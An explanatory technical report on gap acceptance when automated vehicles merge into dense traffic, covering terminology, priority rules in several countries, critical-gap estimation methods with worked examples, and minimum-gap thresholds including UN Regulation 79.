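# Gap acceptance in automated merging, and what happens when the host vehicle does not yield

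## The vehicles, spaces and stages of a merge

Gap acceptance is the decision to enter a stream of traffic through the space between two of its vehicles. *Modeling Gap Acceptance at Freeway Merges* (Lee, 2006) reviews models of how human drivers make this decision, dating back to 1961. Developers of automated vehicles use a simplified version as a control rule, in which the software measures the space and starts to move the vehicle across only if the space exceeds a minimum. In light traffic, the vehicle can merge under this rule without help from other drivers. In dense traffic, the space is often too small until another driver enlarges it, which that driver may choose not to do.

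*Would You Trust a Vehicle Merging into Your Lane?* (Goto and Eder, 2023) describes a driving-simulator study on a road with two lanes in the same direction, the left of which ends in 200 m. Cars fill the right lane, moving at 4.4 m/s (about 16 km/h) with 10 m between them. An automated car in the left lane is moving at the same speed and needs a place in the column before its lane ends, in about 45 seconds. Volunteers drove a car in the column and rated the automated car that tried to merge ahead of them.

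### Three vehicles and the space between them

The merging vehicle is in the left lane, heading for a space between two cars in the right lane. The car in front of that space is the leading vehicle. The car behind it is the host vehicle, whose driver will have to follow the merging vehicle if the merge succeeds.

The gap is the free road between the leading vehicle's rear bumper and the host vehicle's front bumper, here 10 m. Once the merging vehicle is alongside, its own length splits the gap into two parts. The lead gap runs from the leading vehicle's rear bumper to the merging vehicle's front bumper, and the lag gap runs from the merging vehicle's rear bumper to the host vehicle's front bumper. Both are distances along the road, so they exist before the merging vehicle has moved sideways at all. They add up as follows:

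gap = lead gap + length of merging vehicle + lag gap

A 4.5 m car exactly in the middle of the 10 m gap has 2.75 m in front and 2.75 m behind, a little over half a car length each. The merging vehicle can speed up or slow down slightly to gain space at one end and lose it at the other, but it cannot change the total. The total grows only if the leading vehicle pulls ahead or the host vehicle drops back. In a slow column, the cars further ahead limit the leading vehicle, so the host driver is the one who can make room.

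The term "host vehicle" has two opposite uses. Goto and Eder use it for the car in the main lane. Other engineers use it for the car that carries the system they are describing, which at a merge is usually the car trying to get in. D'sa, Rajab and colleagues (2019), in *Merge Behavior Systems and Methods for Merging Vehicles*, a Honda patent application, claim a system for "a host vehicle positioned in a merge lane", although their description also allows the host vehicle to be a main-lane car. Woo, Nishimura and Iwasa (2026), in *Human-Like Decision Making for Automatic Lane Changes at Congested Highway On-Ramp*, also put the host vehicle in the merging lane. A host vehicle that slows down near the end of the lane is therefore an automated car running out of road in Woo and colleagues' paper, but a driver making room in Goto and Eder's.

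| Source | Vehicle changing lane | Vehicle behind the gap | Vehicle ahead of the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goto and Eder | merging vehicle | host vehicle | leading vehicle |
| Woo and colleagues | host vehicle | rear vehicle | lead vehicle |
| D'sa and colleagues | host vehicle (usually) | following vehicle | preceding vehicle |
| Lee | subject vehicle | lag vehicle | lead vehicle |

Some authors avoid the word. *Characterizing Lane-Changing Behavior in Mixed Traffic* (2025) uses "lag vehicle", as Lee does. In research on motion planning, the automated car is often called the "ego vehicle" and the car it must deal with the "target vehicle", as in *Active Interaction-Aware Model Predictive Path Integral via Ego-Conditioned Generative Predictions* (2026). From here on, this report uses "host vehicle" as Goto and Eder do, to mean the vehicle in the target lane that the merging vehicle is trying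 to merge in front of.

### Metres, seconds and headways

Engineers state gaps in metres or seconds. The gap in seconds is the distance divided by the speed of the vehicle behind. At 4.4 m/s, the 10 m gap in the example is about 2.3 seconds. At 100 km/h, it would be less than 0.4 seconds.

A headway is the time between the front bumper of one vehicle passing a point and the front bumper of the next vehicle passing it, so it includes the length of the vehicle in front. If the leading vehicle is 4.5 m long, the headway in the example is 14.5 m divided by 4.4 m/s, or about 3.3 seconds. Treating that headway as a gap would overestimate the free space by the length of the leading vehicle. In the University of Idaho's *Traffic Flow Parameters*, a teaching text, "gap" means only the time and "clearance" means the distance, but below, "gap" covers both, and the unit shows which is meant.

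Whether seconds or metres are the better unit depends on the speed. Bham (2008), in *Analyzing Microscopic Behavior*, a study of lane changes on a Californian freeway, prefers seconds because a driver needs enough time to change lanes safely at the current speed. That is a good argument for flowing traffic, but it is weaker when traffic is very slow. At 1 m/s, a 4 m gap lasts four seconds, but a 4.5 m car does not fit into it. The test therefore has to include distance in very slow traffic, and Goto and Eder set the minimum for their automated car in metres.

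### Why a merge differs from other manoeuvres

Traffic researchers divide lane changes into mandatory and discretionary ones. Lee calls a lane change mandatory when the driver must leave the current lane, for example because it ends, and discretionary when the driver only expects better conditions in the next lane. A driver who wants to overtake but finds no gap can stay in the lane and lose a little time, whereas a merging driver must change lanes before the lane closing point, where the merging lane ends.

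The time available to merge varies widely with the road and the traffic. Goto and Eder also used a 100 m merging lane, which a car travelling at 4.4 m/s covers in about 23 seconds. Woo and colleagues recorded human drivers merging in a simulator, using lanes of 240 m and 480 m beside traffic averaging 20 or 30 km/h. A car keeping pace with that traffic would have between 29 and 86 seconds.

Models of human drivers account for the deadline, as two models reviewed by Lee show. In Ahmed's 1999 model, drivers become more likely to act on a mandatory lane change the longer they have needed to make it, and they are biased against taking the first gap. In Toledo's 2003 model, the need to change lanes gains weight gradually rather than switching on at a fixed point.

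*Freeway Gap Acceptance Behaviors Based on Vehicle Trajectory Analysis*, which draws on recorded vehicle movements from American freeways, found that drivers accepted larger gaps in mandatory lane changes than in discretionary ones. But drivers who still had several lanes to cross were more inclined to accept small gaps. The comparison concerns freeway segments in general, so it does not settle how drivers behave in the last metres of a merging lane, but it is a reason not to assume that urgency always makes drivers accept smaller gaps.

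A merge also differs from crossing or entering a road at a junction, where much of the theory of gap acceptance began. A driver on a side road stops and watches the gaps go past. Each gap is there for a few seconds and then it is gone. A merging driver, as Bham points out, looks for a gap while moving. If the merging vehicle matches the speed of the column, the same gap stays beside it for as long as the lane lasts. (Bham also notes that at junctions a "lag gap" is the first gap available to a driver who has come to a stop, which has nothing to do with the lag gap defined above.)

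This gives the two drivers time to react to each other. Older lane-changing models ignored these reactions and assumed that drivers decide without interference from vehicles in the lane they want to enter. Lee cites Hidas's 2002 objection that this assumption fails in congested merging areas, where drivers do interfere with one another and do yield. D'sa and colleagues write that in dense traffic, a merging driver may have to rely on main-lane drivers to create the gap and cannot be sure that any of them will.

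### Who has priority

The host driver normally has priority. Under Article 25 of the *Convention on Road Traffic* (1968), the Vienna treaty on which many national traffic codes are based, drivers entering a motorway must give way to vehicles already on it. The treaty defines giving way narrowly, as not continuing a manoeuvre that might compel others to change speed or direction "abruptly". Under this definition, a merging driver may cause the host driver to ease off the accelerator but not to brake hard.

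National guidance is similar and sometimes stricter. Under Britain's Highway Code, drivers joining a motorway should give priority to the traffic on it and match their speed to fit in (rule 259, *Motorways (253 to 274)*). Drivers changing lanes on any road should not force anyone to change course or speed, and the rule is not limited to abrupt changes (rule 133, *General rules, techniques and advice for all drivers and riders*). In Australia, the Queensland Government requires a driver whose marked lane ends to give way to traffic in the next lane. Where the road has no lane markings, the vehicle ahead goes first. Queensland also advises motorway drivers to adjust their speed or lane so that others can enter.

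The main exception is the zipper rule, under which vehicles from two lanes take turns. Where a lane ends, German law requires drivers in the continuing lane to let the blocked vehicles in alternately, immediately before the road narrows, according to the text of the regulation published by Forum Verlag. According to the broadcaster DW, the rule overrides the normal right of way when lanes merge in congestion. Britain recommends merging in turn only at very low speed and where it is safe and appropriate.

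These differences matter for an automated car because a host driver's refusal to yield can be lawful at a motorway entry and unlawful at roadworks a few kilometres further on. The car's designers also cannot assume that people know which rule applies. Belgium requires zipper merging where a lane ends in slow traffic and fines drivers 55 euros for ignoring the rule, but traffic entering a motorway must still give way. According to VRT NWS's *6 in 10 badly informed about zipper method*, 60 percent of motorists think zipper merging applies in places where it does not, and motorway entries are the main source of confusion.

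### The five phases of a cooperative merge

A cooperative merge is one for which the host driver makes room beforehand. Goto and Eder divide it into five phases.

In the first phase the merging vehicle approaches the merging section, and the host driver cannot see it yet.

In the second phase, the host driver can see the merging vehicle, and the merging vehicle's software selects a space to aim for. Woo and colleagues' system, for example, considers the five nearest gaps and describes each with 21 features, such as its size, the speeds around it, whether it is growing or shrinking, and how much of the merging lane remains. A model trained on human choices then estimates how likely a person would be to pick each gap. If no gap scores above a threshold, the system postpones the choice.

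The third phase is negotiation. In Goto and Eder's simulator, the merging vehicle matches the speed of the leading vehicle and switches on its indicator. The host driver may or may not notice this, and decides whether to let the car in. The two sides can communicate through little more than position, speed and the indicator.

In the fourth phase, the software checks the gap against its minimum-gap threshold, below which it will not start to merge. If the gap is large enough, the merging vehicle moves across, which takes about six seconds in Goto and Eder's scenario. If the gap is too small, the vehicle gives up on that space. Human drivers also have a minimum, called the critical gap, which nobody can observe directly.

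In the fifth phase, after a successful merge, the merging vehicle and the host vehicle gradually restore a safe distance.

The software checks the gap after the negotiation, so it measures the gap as the host driver has left it. The original 10 m may have grown to 14 m by then, or shrunk to 7 m. Because the lane change comes last and takes six seconds, just under 40 seconds remain on the 200 m lane for finding a space and persuading a driver, and about 17 seconds remain on the 100 m lane.

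D'sa and colleagues place their check at a similar point. Their system predicts where the car will be able to merge, adjusts the car's speed to get close to that place, and only then tests whether the gap is big enough. If it is not, the system can return to the second phase by predicting a new merge location and trying again. A second attempt is useful if a better gap is within reach. In a dense column, the next gap is probably much the same size, the driver behind it also has priority, and every attempt uses up some of the lane. The car might still merge behind the host vehicle, but it needs a gap there too. This leaves open what the car should do if the check never passes.

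## The critical gap and how it is estimated

The critical gap is the smallest gap that a given driver would accept. Traffic engineers developed the idea for junctions, to calculate how many vehicles can leave a side road in an hour. The *Highway Capacity Manual*, the American handbook for such calculations, defines it as the shortest interval in major-road traffic that lets one vehicle enter from the minor road, according to *Unsignalized Intersections*, an online restatement of the 2022 edition. Drivers reject any shorter interval and accept any that is equal or longer. The manual now uses the term "critical headway" because it works with headways, which are easier to record than gaps.

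That definition suits a driver waiting at a stop line. *Modeling Driver Behavior During Merge Maneuvers* (Kou and Machemehl, 1997), a study of drivers on motorway entrance ramps, defines the critical gap more broadly as the smallest gap that a ramp driver will consider acceptable. Under this definition, the critical gap can change with the driver's speed or the remaining lane length. It can also differ between drivers, or for the same driver from one moment to the next.

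### The classical assumptions

Most junction guides assume that each driver has one fixed threshold and takes every gap above it, so a driver who rejects a five-second gap never then accepts a four-second one. The simplest version also gives all drivers the same threshold. Troutbeck and Brilon, in *Unsignalized Intersection Theory*, a chapter of a US federal monograph on traffic flow, call these assumptions unrealistic but keep them because the errors largely cancel. Differences between drivers reduce the number of vehicles that can leave the side road, while inconsistency in each driver's choices increases it, and the net effect is only a few percent.

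This is a reasonable defence when the aim is an hourly total, but it does not help predict what one driver will do. If all drivers shared a threshold, the share accepting a gap would jump from zero to 100 percent at that value. Kou and Machemehl's review of earlier work includes a curve that Herman and Weiss fitted in 1961 to vehicles on a highway ramp. The curve starts at 0.7 seconds and reaches about 64 percent at 2 seconds and 92 percent at 4 seconds. This gradual rise could occur because each driver has a fixed but different threshold, or because each driver's threshold varies. The same review cites Bottom and Ashworth (1978), who found that more than 85 percent of the variation may lie within individual drivers.

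An automated vehicle with a fixed minimum-gap threshold meets the classical assumptions by design, because it applies the same threshold to every gap no matter how long it has waited. The theory therefore describes such a vehicle better than it describes human drivers, for whom engineers developed it.

### Why nobody can measure it directly

An observer at the roadside sees only which gaps a driver rejects and which one the driver accepts. TU Delft's *Gap-acceptance theory and models*, a textbook chapter, gives the example of a driver who rejects gaps of 3, 9, 12 and 7 seconds and then accepts one of 19 seconds. This driver's critical gap is between 12 and 19 seconds. The other three rejections add no information, because a consistent driver who rejects 12 seconds would also reject anything shorter. If a driver accepts the first gap, there is no rejected gap to set a lower limit.

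A sound method of estimating the critical gap has to use rejected gaps as well as accepted ones. The average accepted gap is too high an estimate, because drivers accept long gaps as well as those that only just meet their minimum. In another of TU Delft's examples, the critical gaps of a group of drivers are spread evenly between 7 and 13 seconds, so the median is 10 seconds. When the traffic offers them gaps of between 5 and 15 seconds, the median accepted gap is about 12 seconds. On a quieter road it would be higher still, although the drivers would be no more cautious. The 1985 edition of the *Highway Capacity Manual* mistakenly defined the critical gap as the median headway that drivers accept.

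### Raff's crossing curves

The oldest method still in common use is Raff's, from 1950. It uses lags, where a lag is the time between a driver's arrival and the arrival of the next vehicle on the major road. The analyst records each driver's lag and whether the driver accepted it, then plots the number of accepted lags shorter than t, which rises with t, and the number of rejected lags longer than t, which falls. The estimate is the value of t at which the two curves cross.

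Raff excluded later gaps because a cautious driver may reject many of them and so be counted many times. According to Kou and Machemehl, excluding them avoids bias in theory but wastes much of the data. Researchers still use Raff's method because it needs only counting.

### Maximum likelihood

The maximum likelihood method uses the largest gap each driver rejected, r, and the gap that driver accepted, a. The analyst assumes that critical gaps across the population follow a distribution of a certain form, and finds the parameters that make the observed pairs of r and a most probable. If F(x) is the share of drivers whose critical gap is below x, the probability that a driver's critical gap lies between r and a is F(a) − F(r). The likelihood is the product of these probabilities over all drivers.

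The table below illustrates this with five invented drivers. It uses an assumed normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1 second and compares three possible means, to keep the arithmetic short.

| Driver | Largest rejected gap | Accepted gap | Probability if mean is 4 s | If mean is 4.5 s | If mean is 5 s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 s | 5 s | 0.68 | 0.62 | 0.48 |
| B | 2 s | 4 s | 0.48 | 0.30 | 0.16 |
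| C | 4 s | 7 s | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.82 |
| D | 3 s | 6 s | 0.82 | 0.87 | 0.82 |
| E | 5 s | 6 s | 0.14 | 0.24 | 0.34 |
| All five (product) | | | 0.018 | 0.027 | 0.017 |

A mean critical gap of 4.5 seconds fits best. Driver B's choices fit a lower mean better and driver E's a higher one, and the product of the drivers' likelihoods accounts for both. The average accepted gap is 5.6 seconds, which would overestimate the critical gap by more than a second. Applying Raff's count to the same ten gaps puts the crossing between 4 and 5 seconds, so the two methods give consistent results for these data.

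In practice, a computer varies the standard deviation as well as the mean. Troutbeck and Brilon recommend a log-normal distribution, which has no negative values and a long tail for cautious drivers. They also describe tests of ten estimation methods on simulated drivers with preset critical gaps. Maximum likelihood was among the best, as was a simpler procedure by Ashworth (1968). Ashworth's procedure fits a curve to the share of gaps accepted at each size, then takes the curve's mean and subtracts its variance multiplied by the traffic flow.

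If an inconsistent driver accepts a gap smaller than one already rejected, F(a) − F(r) is negative, and the analyst has to alter or discard the record. The method also fails if every driver accepts the first gap, because there are then no lower limits on the critical gap. Merging comes close to this case. At the Houston ramp where Kou and Machemehl collected their main data, fewer than 7 percent of drivers had rejected any gap before they merged.

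### Logit and probit models

Logit and probit models treat every gap as a separate yes-or-no decision and can take account of more than its size. The analyst first chooses the inputs, such as the gap in seconds, the difference in speed and the remaining distance. The model multiplies each input by a coefficient and adds the results to a constant, which gives a score V. A logit model converts the score into a probability of acceptance:

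P(accept) = 1 / (1 + e^(−V))

A computer then finds the coefficients that make the observed decisions most probable. A probit model works the same way but uses the normal distribution instead of the logistic curve. Kou and Machemehl tried both and got almost identical results. The critical gap is the value at which acceptance and rejection are equally likely, which is where V = 0. In their simplest model, the only input is the time gap g to the vehicle behind, and V = −2.037 + 5.406g. This gives a critical gap of about 0.38 seconds, but such a short estimate is based on very few rejections.

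Their best model replaced the time gap with angular velocity, the rate at which the angle to the approaching vehicle changes as the merging driver sees it. Angular velocity combines distance and speed in one quantity. For small angles, it is roughly the sideways extent of the approaching vehicle times its closing speed, divided by the square of the distance. A vehicle that is near and closing fast has a high angular velocity, and one that is falling back has a negative one. With angular velocity ω in radians per second and the remaining lane D in feet, the model is:

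P(accept) = 1 / (1 + e^(−30.857 + 94.877ω + 0.0489D))

A driver is as likely to accept a gap as to reject it at an angular velocity of about 0.016 when 600 feet (183 m) of lane is left, and at about 0.17 when 300 feet (91 m) is left. For a vehicle closing at 5 m/s with a sideways extent of 3 m, the acceptable distance therefore falls from about 30 m to about 9 m.

A change that large is doubtful given how few rejections there were, but its direction is more credible. Kou and Machemehl cite a logit study by Kita (1993), which also found that merging drivers tend to accept smaller gaps as they approach the end of the lane.

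### How often a long enough gap appears

Once the critical gap is known, a short calculation gives the chance that a random gap is long enough. Suppose that vehicles pass a point at random, at an average rate of q per second. The number that pass in t seconds then follows the Poisson distribution:

P(n vehicles in t seconds) = (qt)^n × e^(−qt) / n!

A gap is longer than t if no vehicle arrives within t seconds of the last one. Setting n to zero gives:

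P(gap longer than t) = e^(−qt)

Strictly, these are headways, which junction theory treats as gaps. At 1,800 vehicles an hour, q is 0.5 per second. For a critical gap of 4 seconds, qt is 2, and the probability p that a gap is long enough is e^(−2), or about 0.135. A driver rejects (1 − p)/p gaps on average before finding one, which is 6.4 here. By chance alone, nearly a quarter of drivers would reject ten or more.

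The mean wait is only about 8.8 seconds, because the rejected gaps are short. Gaps of under 4 seconds last 1.37 seconds on average in this traffic, and a driver rejects an average of 6.4 of them. The general formula for the mean wait is (e^(qt) − 1)/q − t. Troutbeck and Brilon call this Adams' delay, after work published in 1936, and also give a longer version for traffic that is not randomly spaced.

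Real traffic is not quite random, since vehicles have length and drivers keep some distance. At 1,800 vehicles an hour, the random model predicts nearly 90 headways an hour of less than a tenth of a second. At junctions, engineers often tolerate this error because drivers would reject such short gaps anyway. In a busy lane, however, the space that vehicles need to keep between them leaves less room for long gaps. The table shows the results of Troutbeck and Brilon's formulas for the same flow and 4-second critical gap, with different assumptions about spacing.

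| Spacing at 1,800 vehicles an hour | Chance that a gap exceeds 4 s | Mean wait |
|---|---|---|
| Random, no minimum | 0.135 | 8.8 s |
| Random, but never less than 1 s apart | 0.050 | 35 s |
| Half of the vehicles follow at exactly 1 s, the rest at random beyond 1 s | 0.112 | 12 s |
| All vehicles exactly 2 s apart | 0 | no end |

Bunching helps the waiting driver because vehicles that travel close together leave longer gaps between bunches. At the same flow of 1,800 vehicles an hour, evenly spaced vehicles would pass every 2 seconds and never leave a 4-second gap.

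The calculation also assumes a stationary observer, whereas a merging vehicle moves with the traffic. If it travels at 80 percent of the speed of the target lane, vehicles overtake it at a fifth of the rate, so on average one passes every 10 seconds instead of every 2. Drivers on the Houston ramp typically spent four to seven seconds in the acceleration lane before merging, which helps explain why so few of them rejected a gap.

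A merging driver is also more likely than a driver at a stop line to succeed at the first gap, but may not get a second one. Long gaps take up more of the road, so a vehicle that comes alongside random traffic at an arbitrary point is more likely to be next to one. In the example, the chance that this first gap exceeds 4 seconds is about 0.41.

### Lead gap and lag gap

For a merge, the rule has two critical values, and the driver accepts only if both the lead gap and the lag gap pass. Suppose a driver in a 4.5 m car has a critical lead gap of 3 m and a critical lag gap of 4 m. A 13 m gap has room for this car, but if the car is near the front of the gap, with 1 m ahead and 7.5 m behind, the lead gap is too short. The driver can correct that by dropping back 2 m. No position works in the 10 m gap of Goto and Eder's column, because the two minimums and the car add up to 11.5 m.

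When the merging driver cannot adjust position, the probability of accepting the gap is at most the lower of the probabilities that each of its two parts is acceptable. If the two are independent, the probability of acceptance is their product. For example, if each part is acceptable half of the time, both are acceptable a quarter of the time.

It is less clear whether human drivers give equal attention to both parts. Kou and Machemehl found that the speed, distance and time gap to the vehicle ahead had no significant effect on acceptance. Drivers appeared to decide mainly by the vehicle behind. Some drivers merged immediately after being overtaken, very close behind the passing vehicle, which was safe enough because that vehicle was pulling away. A small lead gap is less comfortable when both vehicles move at the same speed. The Houston data come from stable traffic and exclude stop-and-go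 conditions, where drivers often force their way in or rely on someone to let them in.

### Impatience and different kinds of driver

A fixed critical gap cannot represent drivers who accept shorter gaps as they wait. In *Generalized Gap Acceptance Models for Unsignalized Intersections*, Abhishek, Boon and Mandjes (2018) give the driver a new critical gap at each attempt, normally smaller than the one before. A small drop greatly reduces the number of rejected gaps. In the random traffic above, a driver who requires 4 seconds at the first attempt and 3 seconds after that would reject 3.9 gaps on average, compared with 6.4 for a driver who always requires 4 seconds.

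Their model also divides drivers into classes, each with its own series of critical gaps, so a truck can need a larger gap than a motorcycle at every attempt. Within a class, the critical gap varies at random at each attempt. Earlier models assumed either that each driver keeps one critical gap or that each driver picks a new one every time. Abhishek and colleagues consider it unlikely that one driver's critical gap varies widely, and they use the random part for small variations. That is hard to reconcile with Bottom and Ashworth's 85 percent, unless much of the variation within drivers comes from impatience.

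The model also adds the merging time, which is the part of the critical gap that the vehicle actually uses. A driver may want a 6-second gap but use only 4 seconds of it, leaving 2 seconds that count towards the next driver's gap. The model uses merging times to calculate queues and capacity on a side road. It still needs measured critical gaps as inputs, and it does not measure how impatient real drivers are.

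The evidence on whether drivers accept smaller gaps the longer they wait is mixed. In a Canadian study of left turns, summarised by TU Delft, drivers at the front of the queue accepted larger gaps as their delay grew to 30 seconds, and smaller ones only after that. On the Houston ramp, drivers who had rejected a gap did not behave visibly differently from those who had not. Kou and Machemehl therefore dropped the number of rejected gaps from their model and kept the remaining distance. Merging drivers may feel more pressure from the approaching end of the lane than from the time they have already waited.

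### Misjudged gaps and outside influences

All of these methods assume that drivers know how long a gap is. Sharma, Chakroborty and Chakraborty (2025), in *Modeling gap acceptance behavior allowing for perceptual distortions and exogenous influences*, drop that assumption. In their model, the driver compares the critical gap with a perceived gap:

perceived gap = (α e^(−g/k) + β) × g × ε

Here g is the measured gap, and α, β and k are constants. The bracketed term is a systematic bias, consistent with psychological experiments in which people overestimate short durations and underestimate long ones. The last term, ε, is a random error with a mean of 1. Because of this error, even a driver with a fixed threshold will accept a gap of a given length on one occasion and reject it on another, so some apparent inconsistency may be misjudgement of the gap.

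A threshold in the driver's mind is of little use to engineers who time gaps, so Sharma and colleagues convert it into a threshold for measured gaps. They choose this threshold so that drivers would accept the same overall share of gaps. They tested the method on about 2,700 vehicles turning across oncoming traffic at two junctions in Kanpur and Bikaner, India. They calculated the mean wait implied by each estimate of the critical gap and compared it with the observed mean wait.

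| Method | Critical gap, Kanpur | Calculated wait (observed) | Critical gap, Bikaner | Calculated wait (observed) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raff | 3.70 s | 3.42 s (5.34 s) | 2.80 s | 2.94 s (5.36 s) |
| Ashworth | 3.69 s | 3.32 s (5.34 s) | 3.00 s | 3.35 s (5.36 s) |
| Troutbeck (maximum likelihood) | 4.61 s | 5.58 s (4.11 s) | 3.61 s | 5.29 s (4.21 s) |
| Sharma and colleagues | 4.40 s | 4.94 s (5.34 s) | 3.60 s | 5.05 s (5.36 s) |

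The new method comes closest to the observed waits at both sites. The choice of method alone moves the estimate by more than 0.8 seconds, so a critical gap means little unless its source also states the estimation method. The observed waits differ for Troutbeck's method because it cannot use drivers who accepted a gap smaller than one they had rejected. Leaving them out removed about a quarter of the data, which suggests that such inconsistency is common.

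Sharma and colleagues then let the critical gap vary with conditions such as the size of the approaching vehicle and how long the driver had waited. In Kanpur, it was 4.0 seconds for two-wheelers and 4.5 seconds for four-wheelers. Four-wheeler drivers wanted 4.8 seconds if the approaching vehicle was a car or larger, but 3.8 seconds if it was smaller, such as a motorbike. Waiting time had the largest effect. When a large vehicle was approaching, four-wheeler drivers wanted 6.9 seconds if they had just arrived and 4.0 seconds if they had waited 10 seconds. The number of gaps already rejected predicted the critical gap nearly as well as waiting time did, and it is easier to record.

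The model treats all drivers of a given vehicle type as alike, but this probably does not explain the fall. Cautious drivers wait longer, so they make up a larger share of those still waiting, which should make the critical gap appear to rise. Most of the fall was between drivers who had not waited and those who had waited even briefly. Sharma and colleagues suggest that drivers judge oncoming gaps more confidently once they have stopped. If that is the reason, the effect may not carry over to a merging driver, who must judge the gap while moving.

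## How large a gap is enough: the thresholds in use

Published minimum-gap thresholds for entering a lane or a junction range from 2 m to more than 100 m. Much of this range is due to differences in speed, and the rest comes mostly from different assumptions about which vehicles may have to brake and how hard. Some thresholds are a fixed distance or time, while others depend on the vehicles' speeds.

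### Fixed distances and fixed times

The automated car in Goto and Eder's slow column uses a fixed threshold of 2 m. No car fits into 2 m, so this must be the clearance at one end of the car, not the whole gap. If a 4.5 m car needs 2 m at each end, it needs a gap of 8.5 m, so the original 10 m gap is already enough. A host driver could then shut the car out by closing up slightly more than 1.5 m.

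The best-known fixed time thresholds come from junctions. Mertens, Ruof and colleagues (2024), in *Fast Long-Term Multi-Scenario Prediction for Maneuver Planning at Unsignalized Intersections*, put the usual critical gap at about 4 seconds for merging from a side road and 6 seconds for crossing. They add that fixed times are valid only where drivers start from rest at a stop line. A vehicle already moving may need more or less time, so their model also uses its speed and the distance it still has to cover.

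The table converts these thresholds at three speeds.

| Speed | 2 m in seconds | 4 s in metres | 6 s in metres |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.4 m/s (16 km/h) | 0.45 s | 17.6 m | 26.4 m |
| 13.9 m/s (50 km/h) | 0.14 s | 55.6 m | 83.3 m |
| 25 m/s (90 km/h) | 0.08 s | 100 m | 150 m |

Neither a fixed distance nor a fixed time works as a threshold at every speed. At 4.4 m/s, a clearance of 2 m is tight but possible. At 25 m/s, the host vehicle covers it in less than a tenth of a second, too quickly for its driver to react. A 4-second threshold is too long for the slow column. The merging vehicle would need 17.6 m behind it and 4.5 m for itself, so the host driver would have to drop back by at least 12 m, even if the merging vehicle had no clearance in front.

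A longer threshold also requires detecting cars farther away. The recordings that Mertens and colleagues used, from a junction in Aachen, show only 35 m of the main road on each side, which a car at 50 km/h covers in about 2.5 seconds. A program could never confirm a 4-second gap from these recordings alone, because another car could always be just out of frame. The researchers had to extend each recorded track backwards by 6 seconds, assuming constant speed. An automated vehicle with short-range rear sensors has the same problem on a fast road.

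Human drivers may judge gaps by distance rather than time. In *Automated Vehicles and Roadmanship*, Peng, Zhu and Lenneman (2022) analysed more than 5,000 gaps that drivers accepted or rejected when turning left across traffic in Jackson, Wyoming. Distance alone predicted the decision correctly in 89.8 percent of cases, and time alone in 83.3 percent. At roundabouts, time predicted decisions as well as distance did. Their explanation is that drivers can judge the speed of a car crossing their field of view, whereas a car coming straight at them only seems to grow larger. A merging driver who sees the host vehicle in a mirror has something closer to the head-on view, so distance may matter more there too, but the study did not cover motorway merging.

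### Thresholds computed from speed

Tang and Hu (2025), in *Analytical Formulation of Autonomous Vehicle Freeway Merging Control with State-Dependent Discharge Rates*, calculate the minimum from the time that vehicles need to react and stop:

critical lag gap = τ + v_u / α

required lead gap = v / α

Here τ is the response time of the driver behind, v_u is the speed of traffic in the target lane, v is the speed of the merging vehicle, and α is the maximum deceleration. The lead gap includes no response time because Tang and Hu assume an automated vehicle does not need one.

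If τ is 1 second and α is 8 m/s², which is hard braking on a dry road, then at 25 m/s the lag gap must be 4.125 seconds and the lead gap 3.125 seconds, or 7.25 seconds in total. This is very cautious. The lag gap is 103 m, but under the same assumptions the host vehicle could stop in 64 m, leaving 39 m to spare even if the merging vehicle stopped instantly. The required distance is so long because v_u/α is the time needed to stop, and a braking car covers only half the distance it would cover in that time at constant speed.

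Tang and Hu then calculate the chance of finding such a gap, using the same random-traffic formula used at junctions. With 1,800 vehicles an hour in the target lane, 2.7 percent of headways exceed 7.25 seconds, about a fifth of the share that exceeds 4 seconds.

An older rule by Davis (2018), in *Optimal merging from an on-ramp into a high-speed lane*, applies to a lane reserved for automated vehicles that communicate by radio and travel in platoons. The smallest usable gap is:

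minimum gap = 2hv + D

In this formula, h is the normal time between vehicles (1 second), v is the speed of the lane, and D is the length of a vehicle plus a safety margin (7.5 m). Doubling h leaves a normal following distance both ahead of and behind the merging vehicle. At 38 m/s (137 km/h), the minimum gap is 83.5 m. Vehicles within a platoon are 38 m apart, so a vehicle can merge only between platoons.

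Davis also specifies where in the gap the vehicle should enter. A vehicle that merges at 28 m/s into a 38 m/s lane needs a longer lag gap because the vehicle behind is catching up, and a shorter lead gap because the vehicle in front is pulling away. The rule multiplies the speed difference by 2.5 seconds, adds the result to the lag gap and subtracts it from the lead gap. In this example, that gives 63 m behind and 3 m ahead, plus the safety margin. In Davis's simulations, this adjustment cut the average delay to vehicles already in the lane from almost 0.08 seconds to about 0.01 seconds.

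The vehicle behind must yield in this system. If it is too close, it has to brake at 2 m/s², or in some cases 3 m/s². The rule therefore shows how much room a merge needs when cooperation is guaranteed, which it is not when a car merges in front of a human driver.

### The UN rules for automated lane changes

The United Nations' *UN Regulation No. 79* (2019), on steering equipment, covers systems that change lanes after the driver has requested it. It defines a lane change as critical if a vehicle approaching from behind would have to brake too hard. In the text in force from October 2018, the critical distance is:

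S_critical = (v_rear − v) × t_B + (v_rear − v)² / (2a) + v × t_G

The speed of the approaching vehicle is v_rear, capped at 130 km/h, and v is the speed of the vehicle changing lanes. The formula has three parts:

- For the first 0.4 seconds (t_B) after the lane change starts, the approaching driver does nothing and keeps closing in.
- The driver then brakes at 3 m/s² (a) until the two speeds match.
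- At that point, the distance left must be at least what the vehicle in front travels in 1 second (t_G).

The 0.4 seconds is counted only from the moment a front wheel touches the lane marking. That would be very short for a driver taken by surprise, but the indicator has already been flashing for several seconds by then.

The system must also detect vehicles approaching from at least 55 m behind, according to the wording reproduced by the contract database Law Insider. That distance limits lane changes at low speed. If a car could be approaching undetected at 130 km/h from just beyond 55 m, the vehicle changing lanes must be doing about 85 km/h or more to satisfy the formula. In a slow column of traffic, the next vehicle behind is close enough to detect, so the system can use that vehicle's actual speed.

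Manufacturers have found the formula restrictive. GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle regulations, summarises a proposal to let each manufacturer supply its own formula, on the grounds that the official one requires gaps that are not usually available in some traffic conditions. In June 2021, the World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations, the UN body that adopts these rules, made a smaller change by introducing a tolerance for critical situations, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R79* (2021).

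The regulation has since reached its 04 series of amendments, and the Polish edition, UNECE's *Regulamin ONZ nr 79* (2025), consolidates the text as of January 2025. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R79* (2025), the World Forum adopted a further series in March 2026 to allow approval of vehicles with automated driving systems, including those without manual controls.

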